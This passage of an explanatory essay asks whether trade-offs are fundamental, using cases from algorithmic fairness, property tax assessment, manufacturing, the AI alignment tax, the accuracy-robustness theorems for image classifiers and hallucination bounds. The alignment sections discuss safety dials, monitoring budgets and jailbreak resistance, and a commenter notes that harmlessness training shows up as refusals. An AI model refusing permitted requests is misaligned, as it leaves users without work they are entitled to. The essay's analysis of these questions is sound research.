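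They suggest that precision fell so little because, when a list is short, people just below the cutoff are nearly as likely to have the outcome as people just above it. Suppose that 50 of the 500 places move from one group to another, and that 45% of the people who lose a place would have returned to jail, compared with 43% of those who gain one. The list would then contain one fewer correct prediction on average, so precision would fall by 0.2 percentage points.

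In a first experiment on the Johnson County data, every unadjusted model had a significant disparity, so choosing among them could not have produced a fair list. A simple change to the cutoffs did produce one, which fits the point in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* about looking beyond single algorithms. Rodolfa and colleagues also tried a more complicated method that chose the best model for each group separately, but it did no better than changing the cutoffs.

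The results may not hold everywhere. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger trade-offs where the data predict the outcome much less well for one group. They expect the same where a programme can help a greater share of people, because the cutoffs then fall where fewer people have the outcome and may have to move further to equalise recall. The results don't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because it applies to several fairness measures at once and their measure requires only equal recall.

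### Property taxes in 2,844 counties

The largest study of this kind is *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), which measures unfairness by how regressive a property tax is. Economists call a property tax regressive when owners of cheaper homes pay a higher share of their home's value. American local governments tax a home in proportion to its assessed value, an official estimate of its market price, so errors in assessment can make the tax regressive. Suppose the tax rate is 1%, and a county assesses a $100,000 home at $130,000 and a $400,000 home at $340,000. The first owner pays 1.3% of the home's real value and the second pays 0.85%.

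Much of this regressivity comes from poor data. A buyer can walk through a house before making an offer, while an assessor often knows little more than its size and age. Estimates based on so little information tend to be too close to the local average, which overtaxes cheap homes and undertaxes expensive ones. Perfectly accurate assessments would also be fair, since all owners would pay the same share of their home's value.

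Smith and colleagues used records of 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. They measured accuracy mainly by the average percentage difference between a home's assessed value and its sale price, and checked their results with three measures of regressivity. Assessments were regressive in 98% of counties by one of these measures. Counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones, although this correlation could have other causes.

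They then simulated assessments in 2,059 counties that had enough data. For each county, they trained one model on three property characteristics and another on all the characteristics available, which added between 1 and 12 more. Both models also used the time of sale, learned from earlier sales, and predicted prices in the most recent year. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties. Both improved in 907 of these and moved in opposite directions in the other. The study's figure of more than 99% refers to these 908 counties, not to all 2,059.

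The simple models in this experiment may have been so poor that almost any new information would have improved both measures. So Smith and colleagues ran another test with the counties' actual assessments. They compared a model that used only the existing assessment and the time of sale with one that also used public Census data about the neighbourhood, such as income, education and unemployment. The test covered 1,619 counties and left out states that cap annual increases in assessments. Adding the Census data changed both measures significantly in only 238 counties (15%). Both measures improved in 229 of these (96%), and the other 9 showed a trade-off, usually a small one that may have been noise.

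Using census data also tended to lower assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were black, even though the models did not use race. Like past labels in lending, sale prices are an imperfect standard, because discrimination can lower the price of homes in black neighbourhoods. Smith and colleagues argue that bringing assessments closer to sale prices would still help homeowners there, because the current system overtaxes them even relative to those prices.

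### Why both measures usually improved

More accurate assessments are not always fairer. One of the study's measures, the log coefficient β, describes how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes as the price rises (both on a logarithmic scale). It is 0 for a proportional tax and negative for a regressive one. If two models have the same average prediction, the algebra in Smith and colleagues gives

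change in β = (change in V − change in M) / 2σ²

where V is the variance of the predicted log prices, M is their mean squared error and σ² is the variance of the actual log prices. Better information usually reduces M. It also tends to spread the predictions out, because the model can now recognise cheap and expensive homes, and this increases V. Both changes raise β, so the tax becomes less regressive.

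A county can also reduce the error without new information. Suppose its assessments are proportional on average but noisy, with errors whose variance is half that of log prices. Moving every log assessment a third of the way towards the average would cut the mean squared error by a third, but β would fall from 0 to −⅓. With these two measures, accuracy and fairness can therefore conflict when the information is fixed. The counties in the simulations avoided the conflict by adding information.

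In Cook County, Illinois, for example, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal may correct a mistake, but if most corrections lower the taxes of wealthy owners, assessments overall can become both more accurate and more regressive.

### Distance from the frontier

Smith and colleagues attribute the joint gains to how far current practice falls short of any frontier. In a 2019 survey of assessors, only 16% of offices used automated valuation models, although studies have repeatedly found that these models outperform other methods. The reason offices most often gave for not using them was that their existing methods worked at least as well. The survey was not representative, but it suggests that many counties have much room to improve. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a conflict would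 appear near the frontier, and warn that their findings may not apply to offices already there.

The same argument applies to any pair of objectives. If a system is not on the task frontier, by definition some possible system is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. This is true whatever the frontier's shape. For example, two objectives might each be scored out of 100. In one task, a system can reach 100 on both. In another, the two scores cannot total more than 150, so there is a fundamental trade-off. A system that scores 50 on each objective can gain 25 points on both in either task. The limit in the second task matters only when the total approaches 150.

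A developer whose system scores 50 on each of two objectives may still report a trade-off between them. If she keeps the same data and model and changes only a cutoff or a weight, one score may rise whenever the other falls. She has measured only the effect of that adjustment, and new data or a different method might improve both scores.

By definition, a better system is possible, but people may be unable to find it or afford it. A particular change may also fail to help on both objectives, as the tax appeals show. The argument also needs evidence that the system is far from the frontier. For property taxes, the direct evidence is that better methods and free data exist and most assessors don't use them. In many other fields nobody knows where the task frontier is, so the distance is harder to judge.

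An organisation can often make a good decision without knowing the distance. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* recommends comparing a new model with whatever the organisation does now, which may be a manual rule, an informal habit or nothing. Its example is a system for reducing pretrial detention, which the developers compared with the rule that court services already used. The new system led to a smaller and more equitable population in detention, which was a good reason to prefer it whether or not an even better system would have faced a trade-off.

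## The view that frontiers move but a choice remains

People who hold the third view accept much of the evidence for the other two. They agree that better methods often improve both objectives, but they expect each new frontier to have its own trade-off. Researchers in both manufacturing and AI safety have developed versions of this view.

### Factories near and far from their limits

Manufacturing researchers long disagreed about whether a factory has to choose between low cost, high quality, fast delivery and flexibility. Some thought it did, while others thought that capabilities build on each other, so a factory that improves its quality first will find the rest easier. Schmenner and Swink (1998), in *On theory in operations management*, proposed a theory of performance frontiers that accommodates both views. A factory's asset frontier is the best it could do with its present buildings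 and equipment, and its operating frontier is the best it can do with its present ways of running them. A factory well inside these frontiers can improve in several respects at once. As it gets closer to them, each improvement takes more effort and is more likely to weaken something else.

Suppose a factory throws away a tenth of its output because its machines are badly adjusted. Adjusting them improves quality and lowers cost. Once every machine is well adjusted, the manager may be able to improve quality further only by running the line more slowly, which raises the cost of each item. New machines could improve both again, but the manager would still have to choose how fast to run them. Schmenner and Swink's two frontiers are both method frontiers, because new equipment or practices can move them.

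The evidence for the theory is thin. *Impact pathways* cites a meta-analysis that found no trade-offs between manufacturing capabilities, and concludes that theories of this kind have not been robustly confirmed. The meta-analysis doesn't refute Schmenner and Swink, because most factories may be far from their frontiers. But the same explanation could be given whenever a trade-off fails to appear, so a fair test has to measure a firm's distance from its frontier separately. Nand, Singh and Power (2013), in *Testing an integrated model of operations capabilities*, designed a study of Australian airlines that takes into account each airline's position relative to both frontiers. According to *Zero-sum and frontier trade-offs* (2011), ordinary correlations can detect a conflict in which every gain in one capability means a loss in another, but not one that begins only after a firm has made its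 capabilities fairly compatible.

### Dials in advanced AI

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applied similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argued that any such system will have dials, or settings that make it safer at one end and more capable at the other. His examples include how long developers test the system before release, whether it has to wait for people to understand its plans, how much money and internet access it gets, and how cautiously it interprets laws and customs.

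Testing illustrates the argument best, because some testing improves both capability and safety. Suppose 20 days of testing would be best for a system's capability, because early tests reveal faults the team would want to fix anyway. Suppose also that tests keep catching dangerous faults until day 60. Between day 20 and day 60, each extra day makes the system safer but takes staff and computers away from making it more capable. A tool that ran the same tests in half the time would make the system both safer and more capable, but the team would still have to choose how long to test, now between 10 and 30 days. A decision like this involves no trade-off only if the same choice is best for both objectives, and better tools give no particular reason to expect that.

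Byrnes gives examples instead of a proof, so a design without dials remains conceivable. In such a design, the amount of testing that is best for capability would also have to be enough for safety. If the tests couldn't detect the remaining dangers, more testing would be pointless, but the developers would still have to decide whether to release the system. They would have nothing left to decide if everyone were already certain that the system was safe, but that seems unlikely for a new kind of system.

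Unlike fair hiring as Cooper and Abrams see it, testing draws on a fixed daily supply of staff and computer time. The trade-off therefore depends on how much of these a developer has, and it is milder for a developer with more of both.

Byrnes dislikes dials that trade safety against capability, because ambitious, competitive or desperate people will choose the less safe settings. But he thinks every proposal has such dials, so he considers it a mistake to reject a proposal for having one. He prefers to ask how much capability each proposal would have to give up for safety.

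### Reducing the tax and paying it

People in AI safety call this cost the alignment tax. A system is aligned if it pursues the goals people intend it to have. *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The cost may be money, developers' time, computing power or lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning a system destroys all its performance.

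In a 2020 talk, summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two approaches to this tax. One is to move the frontier by reducing the tax, for instance by making existing algorithms easier to align. The other is to get companies and governments to accept the tax and choose a safer point on the existing frontier, either by persuading them individually or by helping them coordinate.

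Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* draws the same distinction between better safety techniques and a larger safety budget, the amount of usefulness a developer will give up for safety. Suppose a developer will give up 5% of a system's usefulness, and that monitoring reduces usefulness by 4% and extra testing by 3%. The developer can use only one of them. It could use both if a new technique cut the loss from monitoring to 2%, or if its staff persuaded it to give up 7%.

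The two approaches affect each other. When one reader objected that enforceable rules matter more than a low tax, Byrnes agreed that rules help and that it is useful if outsiders can check where a dial is set. But he added that people evade an 80% tax more than a 0.1% tax under any system of enforcement, and that research on advanced AI would be easy to hide. Redwood Research points out that progress in capability can also increase the safety budget, because if a developer gains less and less from each further advance, it will give up more of them for safety.

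This model assumes that the developer gets the most safety it can for each unit of usefulness it gives up. Redwood Research thinks that is realistic when a cautious developer is in a race, or when employees who understand the risks negotiate with the company. It expects the model to fail when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, since the company will adopt whatever satisfies them most easily. Such a company may end up well inside the frontier, with measures that are both inconvenient and weak. It could then become safer without giving up any usefulness, and it needs better advice about which measures to adopt.

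### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that the tax could be below zero, because alignment could make a system more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. This made models less toxic and much more useful, and every leading company adopted it. The essay quotes a 2022 paper in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that such training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) less capable and larger models more capable. Its other example is rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The essay credits this with a fourfold improvement in how well OpenAI's o1 resisted a difficult set of jailbreaks, which are prompts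 written to get around a model's safeguards. But o1 probably differed from earlier models in other ways too, so that figure is weak evidence of the technique's effect.

One commenter objected that the raters in these comparisons probably rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness together. If developers had asked them to reward only helpfulness, the model might have become even more capable. In that case, human feedback improves capability, but rewarding harmlessness reduces it slightly, which users notice when a model refuses a request.

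The disagreement is mostly about the baseline. A model with this training is more capable than the same model without it, so the tax is negative by that comparison. But the most capable system anyone could build is at least as capable as the most capable aligned system, because aligned systems are among the options. By that comparison the tax is never negative, and a developer who cares only about capability would adopt any alignment technique that increased it.

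Another commenter pointed out that alignment research might make AI more useful on average even if the easiest safe, powerful system remained much harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. The essay's examples concern only the average effect, and its authors accepted that this needn't make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. They also concede that trade-offs would remain on the improved curve. They propose looking for techniques that move the whole curve, which is compatible with the third view. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

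### Safety and capability as directions

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) tries to express the idea mathematically. A language model represents text as lists of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Each list is a point in a space with d dimensions. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so moving the point one way makes the model safer, and moving it another way makes it better at, say, algebra. Safety training moves the point, but developers usually penalise large changes, so Young limits the move to a distance B.

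Let the safety direction and the capability direction meet at an angle α. The safety gain, ΔS, is how far the point moves in the safety direction, and the capability change, ΔC, is how far it moves in the capability direction. We want the largest ΔS for each ΔC. A step of length 1 in the safety direction consists of a step of cos α in the capability direction and a step of sin α at right angles to it. If X is how far training moves the point in this perpendicular direction, then

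ΔS = ΔC cos α + X sin α

By Pythagoras's theorem, ΔC² + X² can't exceed B², so X is at most √(B² − ΔC²). Training achieves the largest safety gain by using all the distance that ΔC leaves over:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

With B = 1 and an angle of 120°, for example, a developer can gain 0.87 in safety with no change in capability, or 1 by accepting a capability loss of 0.5.

Young then defines a tax rate, τ, as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability direction (or, with several capabilities, onto the space their directions span). With one capability, τ is cos² α. Young interprets τ = 0 as safety gains that require no loss of capability, and τ = 1 as any safety gain requiring such a loss. The table applies the model to five angles, with B = 1. Its last column, cos(α/2), is the largest gain possible in both objectives at once.

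| Angle | Tax rate τ | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the largest safety gain | Best equal gain on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The tax rate is the same at 60° and 120° because squaring removes the sign, even though the safest model gains capability at 60° and loses it at 120°. The problem is worst at 0°, where the two directions are identical. Safety and capability then rise together, and one outcome is best on both, yet Young calls this trade-off "linear and unavoidable". The unavoidable conflict is at 180°, where the directions are opposite. Young's example of inseparable objectives is that persuasive writing and manipulation may use the same skills. If so, making a model less manipulative would make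 it less persuasive, which corresponds to an angle above 90°.

The tax rate correctly measures how much safety a developer forgoes by holding capability constant. But developers don't need to stop capability from rising. At 60°, a developer who only requires that capability not fall can get the full safety gain of 1.

Young also says that the trade-off vanishes at 90°, but by the definition in the first section it vanishes only at 0°, the only angle with a single best outcome. At 90°, a developer can make the model as safe as possible without losing capability, but one who also wants more capability has to divide the distance B between safety and capability, and can gain at most 0.71 on each.

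Most of this is easy to repair. The formula for the frontier keeps the sign, and Young derives a "negative tax" for cases in which capability gains contribute to safety. Using cos α itself as the rate would distinguish 60° from 120° and give the size of the effect directly, since a τ of 0.25 corresponds to a capability change half as large as the safety gain. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) also recommends treating capability cost as a quantity that can be positive or negative, because alignment sometimes improves capability.

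A training method called *SAVeR²* (2026) already depends on the sign. At each step, it compares the change that would most improve safety with the change that would most improve reasoning. If they conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning, so to a first approximation the step does not reduce reasoning ability. But the paper acknowledges that a severe conflict can remove much of the safety improvement as well. In Young's model, the safety gain available with capability unchanged falls to zero as the angle approaches 180°. A developer using this method avoids losing capability but still has to decide whether the remaining safety gain is enough.

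### Which part shrinks with width

A model usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts cannot all be at right angles to each other, and even unrelated ones overlap a little. Young expects this incidental overlap to shrink as models get wider and have more room. Intrinsic overlap comes from the structure of the data and the task, and would remain in a model of any width. The tax rate therefore has two parts:

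τ = τ₀ + R(d)

The irreducible part, τ₀, is the sum of the squared intrinsic overlaps between safety and each capability. If the m capabilities unrelated to safety point in random directions, the residual, R(d), is about m/d. The squares of a random direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so its squared overlap with any given direction is 1/d on average.

For example, suppose τ₀ is 0.2 and there are 100 unrelated capabilities. The tax rate is about 0.3 at a width of 1,000 and 0.21 at a width of 10,000. But a wider model may also have more capabilities. If it has 1,000 unrelated ones at a width of 10,000, the residual above τ₀ is still 0.1, so the extra width has not helped. The residual disappears only if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width. The residual also overstates the harm, because a random direction is as likely to point towards safety as away from it, and squaring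 counts both as a tax.

Young proposes to test the theory by plotting the tax on each task against width. If the tax falls, the overlap is incidental and larger models will solve the problem. If it levels off, the overlap is intrinsic and the trade-off is fundamental. Plotting each task separately is sensible, since the total tax can level off just because the number of capabilities is growing, but the expected tax on a single unrelated task is 1/d however many others there are.

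A plateau would still be hard to interpret. The tax rate has no sign, so a plateau at 0.25 might belong to a task that safety training keeps improving. Young also describes intrinsic overlap as a property of the data distribution, so a plateau would show at most how much overlap increasing width cannot remove while the data stay the same. Different training data might remove it, which would make the trade-off contingent. Researchers would also have to judge from a few widths whether the curve had levelled off, and fitted ceilings have their own problems.

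The theory has other limits, most of which Young acknowledges. If models don't represent safety and capability as directions, the angles may not describe the trade-off. The formulas apply only to small changes and to average performance, so they don't cover inputs an attacker has chosen to cause a failure. They also take the safety direction as given, so a developer could move a model a long way in a direction that turned out not to be safety.

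The model fits five earlier findings, including the success of methods that keep safety changes at right angles to capabilities. Young does not claim these findings as evidence, because any model that ranges from full conflict to independence would also fit them. The width test is more informative because its result could contradict the theory.

### Evidence since

Nobody seems to have published the plot that Young proposes. The nearest study, *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), compares scores on a reasoning test and a truthfulness test across 63 language models from 16 families. In the Pythia family, whose eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, models that reasoned better were less truthful, with a correlation of −0.989. Among large models from several families, the correlation was positive. The relation changed at a size between 120 million and 7 billion parameters,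 depending on the family. Two families with carefully selected training data showed no conflict at any size tested. The conflict therefore seems contingent in most of these families, though Amin could not fully separate the choice of data from other changes in training.

Amin also divided every score by the model's width, and the negative correlations became positive in all five families tested. The division can produce such a result on its own, so it may not support Young. Suppose one model scores 30 on reasoning and 45 on truthfulness, and another, ten times as wide, scores 60 and 35. Reasoning rises with width while truthfulness falls. Divided by relative width, the second model's scores become 6 and 3.5, so both now fall. Amin acknowledges the problem and points to a separate measurement that doesn't use ratios. The study also used base models, which have had no safety training, so it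 could not make the comparison Young's test requires, between capability before and after alignment.

Canale reviewed how several risks change with model size. Some studies found that the alignment tax shrinks or becomes a bonus in larger models, while one found that size had no effect on one of its tests. Most of the comparisons covered two to five model sizes. Canale also measured a different kind of tax, the computing power needed to reach a fixed safety target. Using published data on small Pythia models that detect spam, he found that the computing power needed to make attacks succeed at most 10% of the time grew as the 0.6th power of model size. The computing power used for the original training grew faster, so the defence fell from about 0.3% of that amount for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

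In a second study, of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the computing needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size. Results for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) were inconclusive. Canale counted a target as met only if accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed within 2 points of its starting value. The study therefore shows how much computing it takes to make a model safer with little loss on that test, but not how much capability a developer would lose without that limit.

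It did use the same training procedure at every size, which a test of Young's theory would also need. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of models on safety, security and privacy, found that a model's balance between safety and usefulness depended mainly on how its developers aligned it, and less on scale alone. A plot of the tax against width for models from different companies might mostly reflect what each company chose to prioritise.

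## Whether the premises of a proof hold for the system in question

An impossibility proof applies to a real system only if the system satisfies its premises, and people who accept the same theorem can disagree about whether it does. Researchers have disagreed in this way about whether image classifiers can be both accurate and robust. One group proved in 2018 that the two objectives must conflict for one kind of data, and another proved in 2020 that they are compatible for a different kind. Both proofs are correct, so the dispute is about which kind of data real photographs resemble.

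### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p and its negative otherwise. Each weak feature is a small number η times the label, plus random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation 1.

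If η is 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But if there are 10,000 weak features, most of the noise cancels out in their average, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.95, a classifier that uses this average is much more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

Suppose an adversary may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Moving every weak feature of a +1 example by 0.06 towards the wrong class changes their average from +0.03 to −0.03, the same as in a −1 example. The classifier that uses this average is then right about 0.1% of the time. One that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because reversing that feature would take a change of more than 1.

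Other classifiers use both kinds of feature, and Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit on the accuracy of all of them under attack. Take 1,000 examples with p = 0.95. The strong feature and the weak features point to the same class in about 950 of them and conflict in the other 50, where the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 10 mistakes. It is most robust if it makes all 10 by following the strong feature, which means following it in one in five of the 50 conflicts. Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class, so they now conflict with the strong feature in the 950 examples where it is right. These examples look the same as the ordinary conflicts, so the classifier again follows the strong feature one time in five and gets only 190 examples right, or 19%.

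For the general case, let u be the probability that the classifier gives the answer both kinds of feature point to when they agree, and v the probability that it follows the weak features when they disagree. Without an attack, its error rate is

δ = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − v)

and under this attack its accuracy is

p(1 − v) + (1 − p)(1 − u)

Multiplying δ by p/(1 − p) gives p(1 − v) plus p²/(1 − p) times (1 − u). Since p is at least ½, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. Therefore

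robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

| Standard accuracy (p = 0.95) | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The classifier that uses only the strong feature attains the values in the last row. The proof holds for any amount of data, any amount of computing power and any type of classifier, so this conflict is logical in the sense used in the first section. But the conflict depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If p were 1, that feature alone would give perfect accuracy and perfect robustness.

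### Why real images might be similar

Tsipras and colleagues designed this task to explain a loss of accuracy they had measured in real networks. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training classified 92.2% of unaltered images correctly, but none after an adversary changed each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it, raised robust accuracy to 41.9% but lowered standard accuracy to 79.6%. With changes of at most 2 steps, robust accuracy was 69.9% and standard accuracy was 89.6%.

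Adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were more. If too little data caused the loss, one would expect it to shrink as the training set grew. The results therefore fit the idea of a conflict in the data, although they cover only one way of training robust networks and datasets of limited size.

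They found more direct evidence in a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. With ordinary training, it used even pixels that were only slightly correlated with the digit, while with adversarial training it ignored them. A classifier with ordinary training that was given only the most informative pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels that were less informative made it more accurate but less robust, much as in the constructed task.

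None of this proves that an accurate and robust classifier is impossible for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that current networks might rely on fragile features even where such a classifier exists.

### A proof that the objectives are compatible

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) started from a different premise, that classes are r-separated, meaning that any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the distance between two images by the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that r-separated classes have a classifier that is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than r.

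The classifier assigns an image to the class that contains the nearest possible example. Suppose an adversary changes a picture of a cat by at most ε, where ε is less than r. The altered picture is within ε of the original. Every possible picture of a dog is at least 2r from the original, so it is at least 2r − ε from the altered picture. Since 2r − ε is greater than ε, the nearest example is still a cat.

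Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four standard datasets. The table gives the smallest distance between two training images from different classes and compares half of that distance with the attack size researchers typically use.

| Dataset | Typical attack, ε | Smallest distance, 2r | r | r ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
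| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 18 |

In every case r is larger than the largest change the attack can make. On CIFAR-10, for example, an altered image is within 0.031 of its original but at least 0.181 from every image of another class in the dataset. Test images were also far enough from training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues had to leave out a few examples, including identical images with different labels; in SVHN they removed three of 73,257 images.

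Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, obtained the same distance for CIFAR-10 when they combined the training and test images. The value of r corresponds to changing every pixel by 27 steps out of 255. If the attacker may make larger changes, the separation argument gives no guarantee.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

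The two theorems never apply to the same task and the same attack. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features are normally distributed, so any combination of them can come from either class. The strong feature is sometimes wrong, so it doesn't separate the classes either. The distance between the two classes is therefore zero, which means they are not r-separated for any positive r.

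The two theorems also consider attacks of different sizes relative to the distance between classes. The average of each weak feature differs by 2η between the two classes, and the 2018 theorem requires an attack of at least 2η, which can shift one class's average to the other's. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers only attacks smaller than half the distance between classes.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to neural networks or image classification, because real images appear to satisfy their premise and not the earlier one. The two theorems are not enough to support this conclusion. Yang and colleagues also have to show that the classes themselves are separated and that someone could find the classifier they proved exists.

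### What measured distances can show

The theorem is about all the images that could occur in each class, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that any dangerously close images must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

But a finite sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. The noise in each feature is independent, so any two examples will almost certainly differ a lot in at least one feature. A short calculation shows that the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart. Half of that is over 30 times the attack of 0.06, a wider margin than in any of the four image datasets. By Yang and colleagues' measure, this sample would appear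 safely separated, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new examples from this task.

If Yang and colleagues had found many pairs of correctly labelled images from different classes within 2ε of each other, their premise would have been false for photographs. They did not find such pairs, but this supports the premise only weakly, because we would expect large distances between images with thousands of pixels whether or not the premise is true.

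Human vision is probably better evidence. People can recognise a cat after changes of this size, and often can't see that anything has changed. That suggests the image still contains enough information to identify the cat. Tsipras and colleagues reply that on some benchmarks the best networks are more accurate than people, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a classifier might be able to match people on both objectives, with a conflict arising only above human accuracy.

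### A classifier that exists but that nobody can find

Even if the classes are separated, the classifier in the proof requires a list of every image that could occur in each class, and developers have only a training set. They could assign each new image to the class of the nearest training image, but the proof does not cover that rule. A new picture of a cat might be 0.5 from the nearest cat in the training set and 0.4 from the nearest dog. The rule would then misclassify it even without an attack, although the classes could still be separated by 0.212. The classifier in the proof avoids this error because its list of cats already includes the new picture.

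In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 93.5% of its CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 43.5% of new images. On unaltered images, it correctly classified 99.8% of the training set and 83.5% of new images. The network was therefore flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on its training images, but had difficulty extending this to new ones.

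They tried to reduce the difficulty with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With one training method, dropout raised standard accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. That is a Pareto improvement, so at least part of the conflict between those scores was contingent. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and with two of the training methods robustness fell slightly. (Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen since, and a later section discusses estimates of its ceiling.)

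Resisting random noise is easier than resisting an adversary, and it may conflict less with accuracy. Siedel and colleagues found that adding a little noise to training images slightly improved accuracy even on clean images. But random noise is rarely the particular change that would fool a network, so this result does not settle whether resisting an adversary conflicts with accuracy.

Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to current training methods. If photographs satisfy their premise, they have ruled out a logical conflict for attacks of the usual size, but a robust classifier might still need far more data than anyone has, or more computing than anyone could do. The first section described artificial tasks with each of these difficulties, but those results apply to photographs only if photographs satisfy the same premises.

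### Calibrated language models and facts seen once

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that calibrated models must hallucinate at a certain rate. Calibration means much the same here as it does for risk scores. On average, the statements that the model produces with a given probability also occur in real text with that probability.

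The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. What a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday is an example. Suppose that 20% of the lunch facts in the training text appear there exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate then implies that about 20% of the lunch facts in further text from the same source would be new. A calibrated model must therefore assign roughly that much probability to lunches absent from its training text. But it can't distinguish the real ones from the imaginary ones, which are vastly more numerous, so about 20% of the lunch statements it produces will be false.

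Under some assumptions about how facts are distributed, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where M is the share of facts that appear once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods and n is the number of training documents. With M = 0.2, a million falsehoods for every fact, and a million documents, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time. For birthdays, however, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The third term is then 0.82, and the bound does not require any hallucinations at all.

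*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a sharper version that does cover birthdays. It also allows for questions, and for training text in which the answer is sometimes "I don't know". If there are 100 million training examples and 20% of them contain a birthday that appears only once, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong about 18% of the time. The paper also shows that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate close to the limit, so the limit could not be much higher.

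Some premises in these proofs make the model's task easier than it is in practice. Kalai and Vempala assume, for example, that the training text contains no errors and that the world never changes. Real developers don't have these advantages, so the unrealistic assumptions don't weaken the conclusion.

The premise that facts are arbitrary limits the conclusion. The theorem gives no reason to expect false statements about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in the training text. Most published papers are mentioned in several places, yet language models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these hallucinations have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity, and that different methods might prevent them.

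### Models that may decline to answer

Calibration is another premise that developers can give up. The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues show why this encourages calibration. If the model assigns too much or too little total probability to the statements it rates as likely, adjusting that total will improve its predictions. Later stages train the model for other purposes and can make it less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage.

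Their example of a model that never hallucinates is a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator. It answers the questions in the database, does sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no false statements, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted a general assistant. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) makes the same point in terms of coverage.

 

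That paper notes that any system can avoid hallucinations by declining every question, so what matters is how many questions it can answer without hallucinating.

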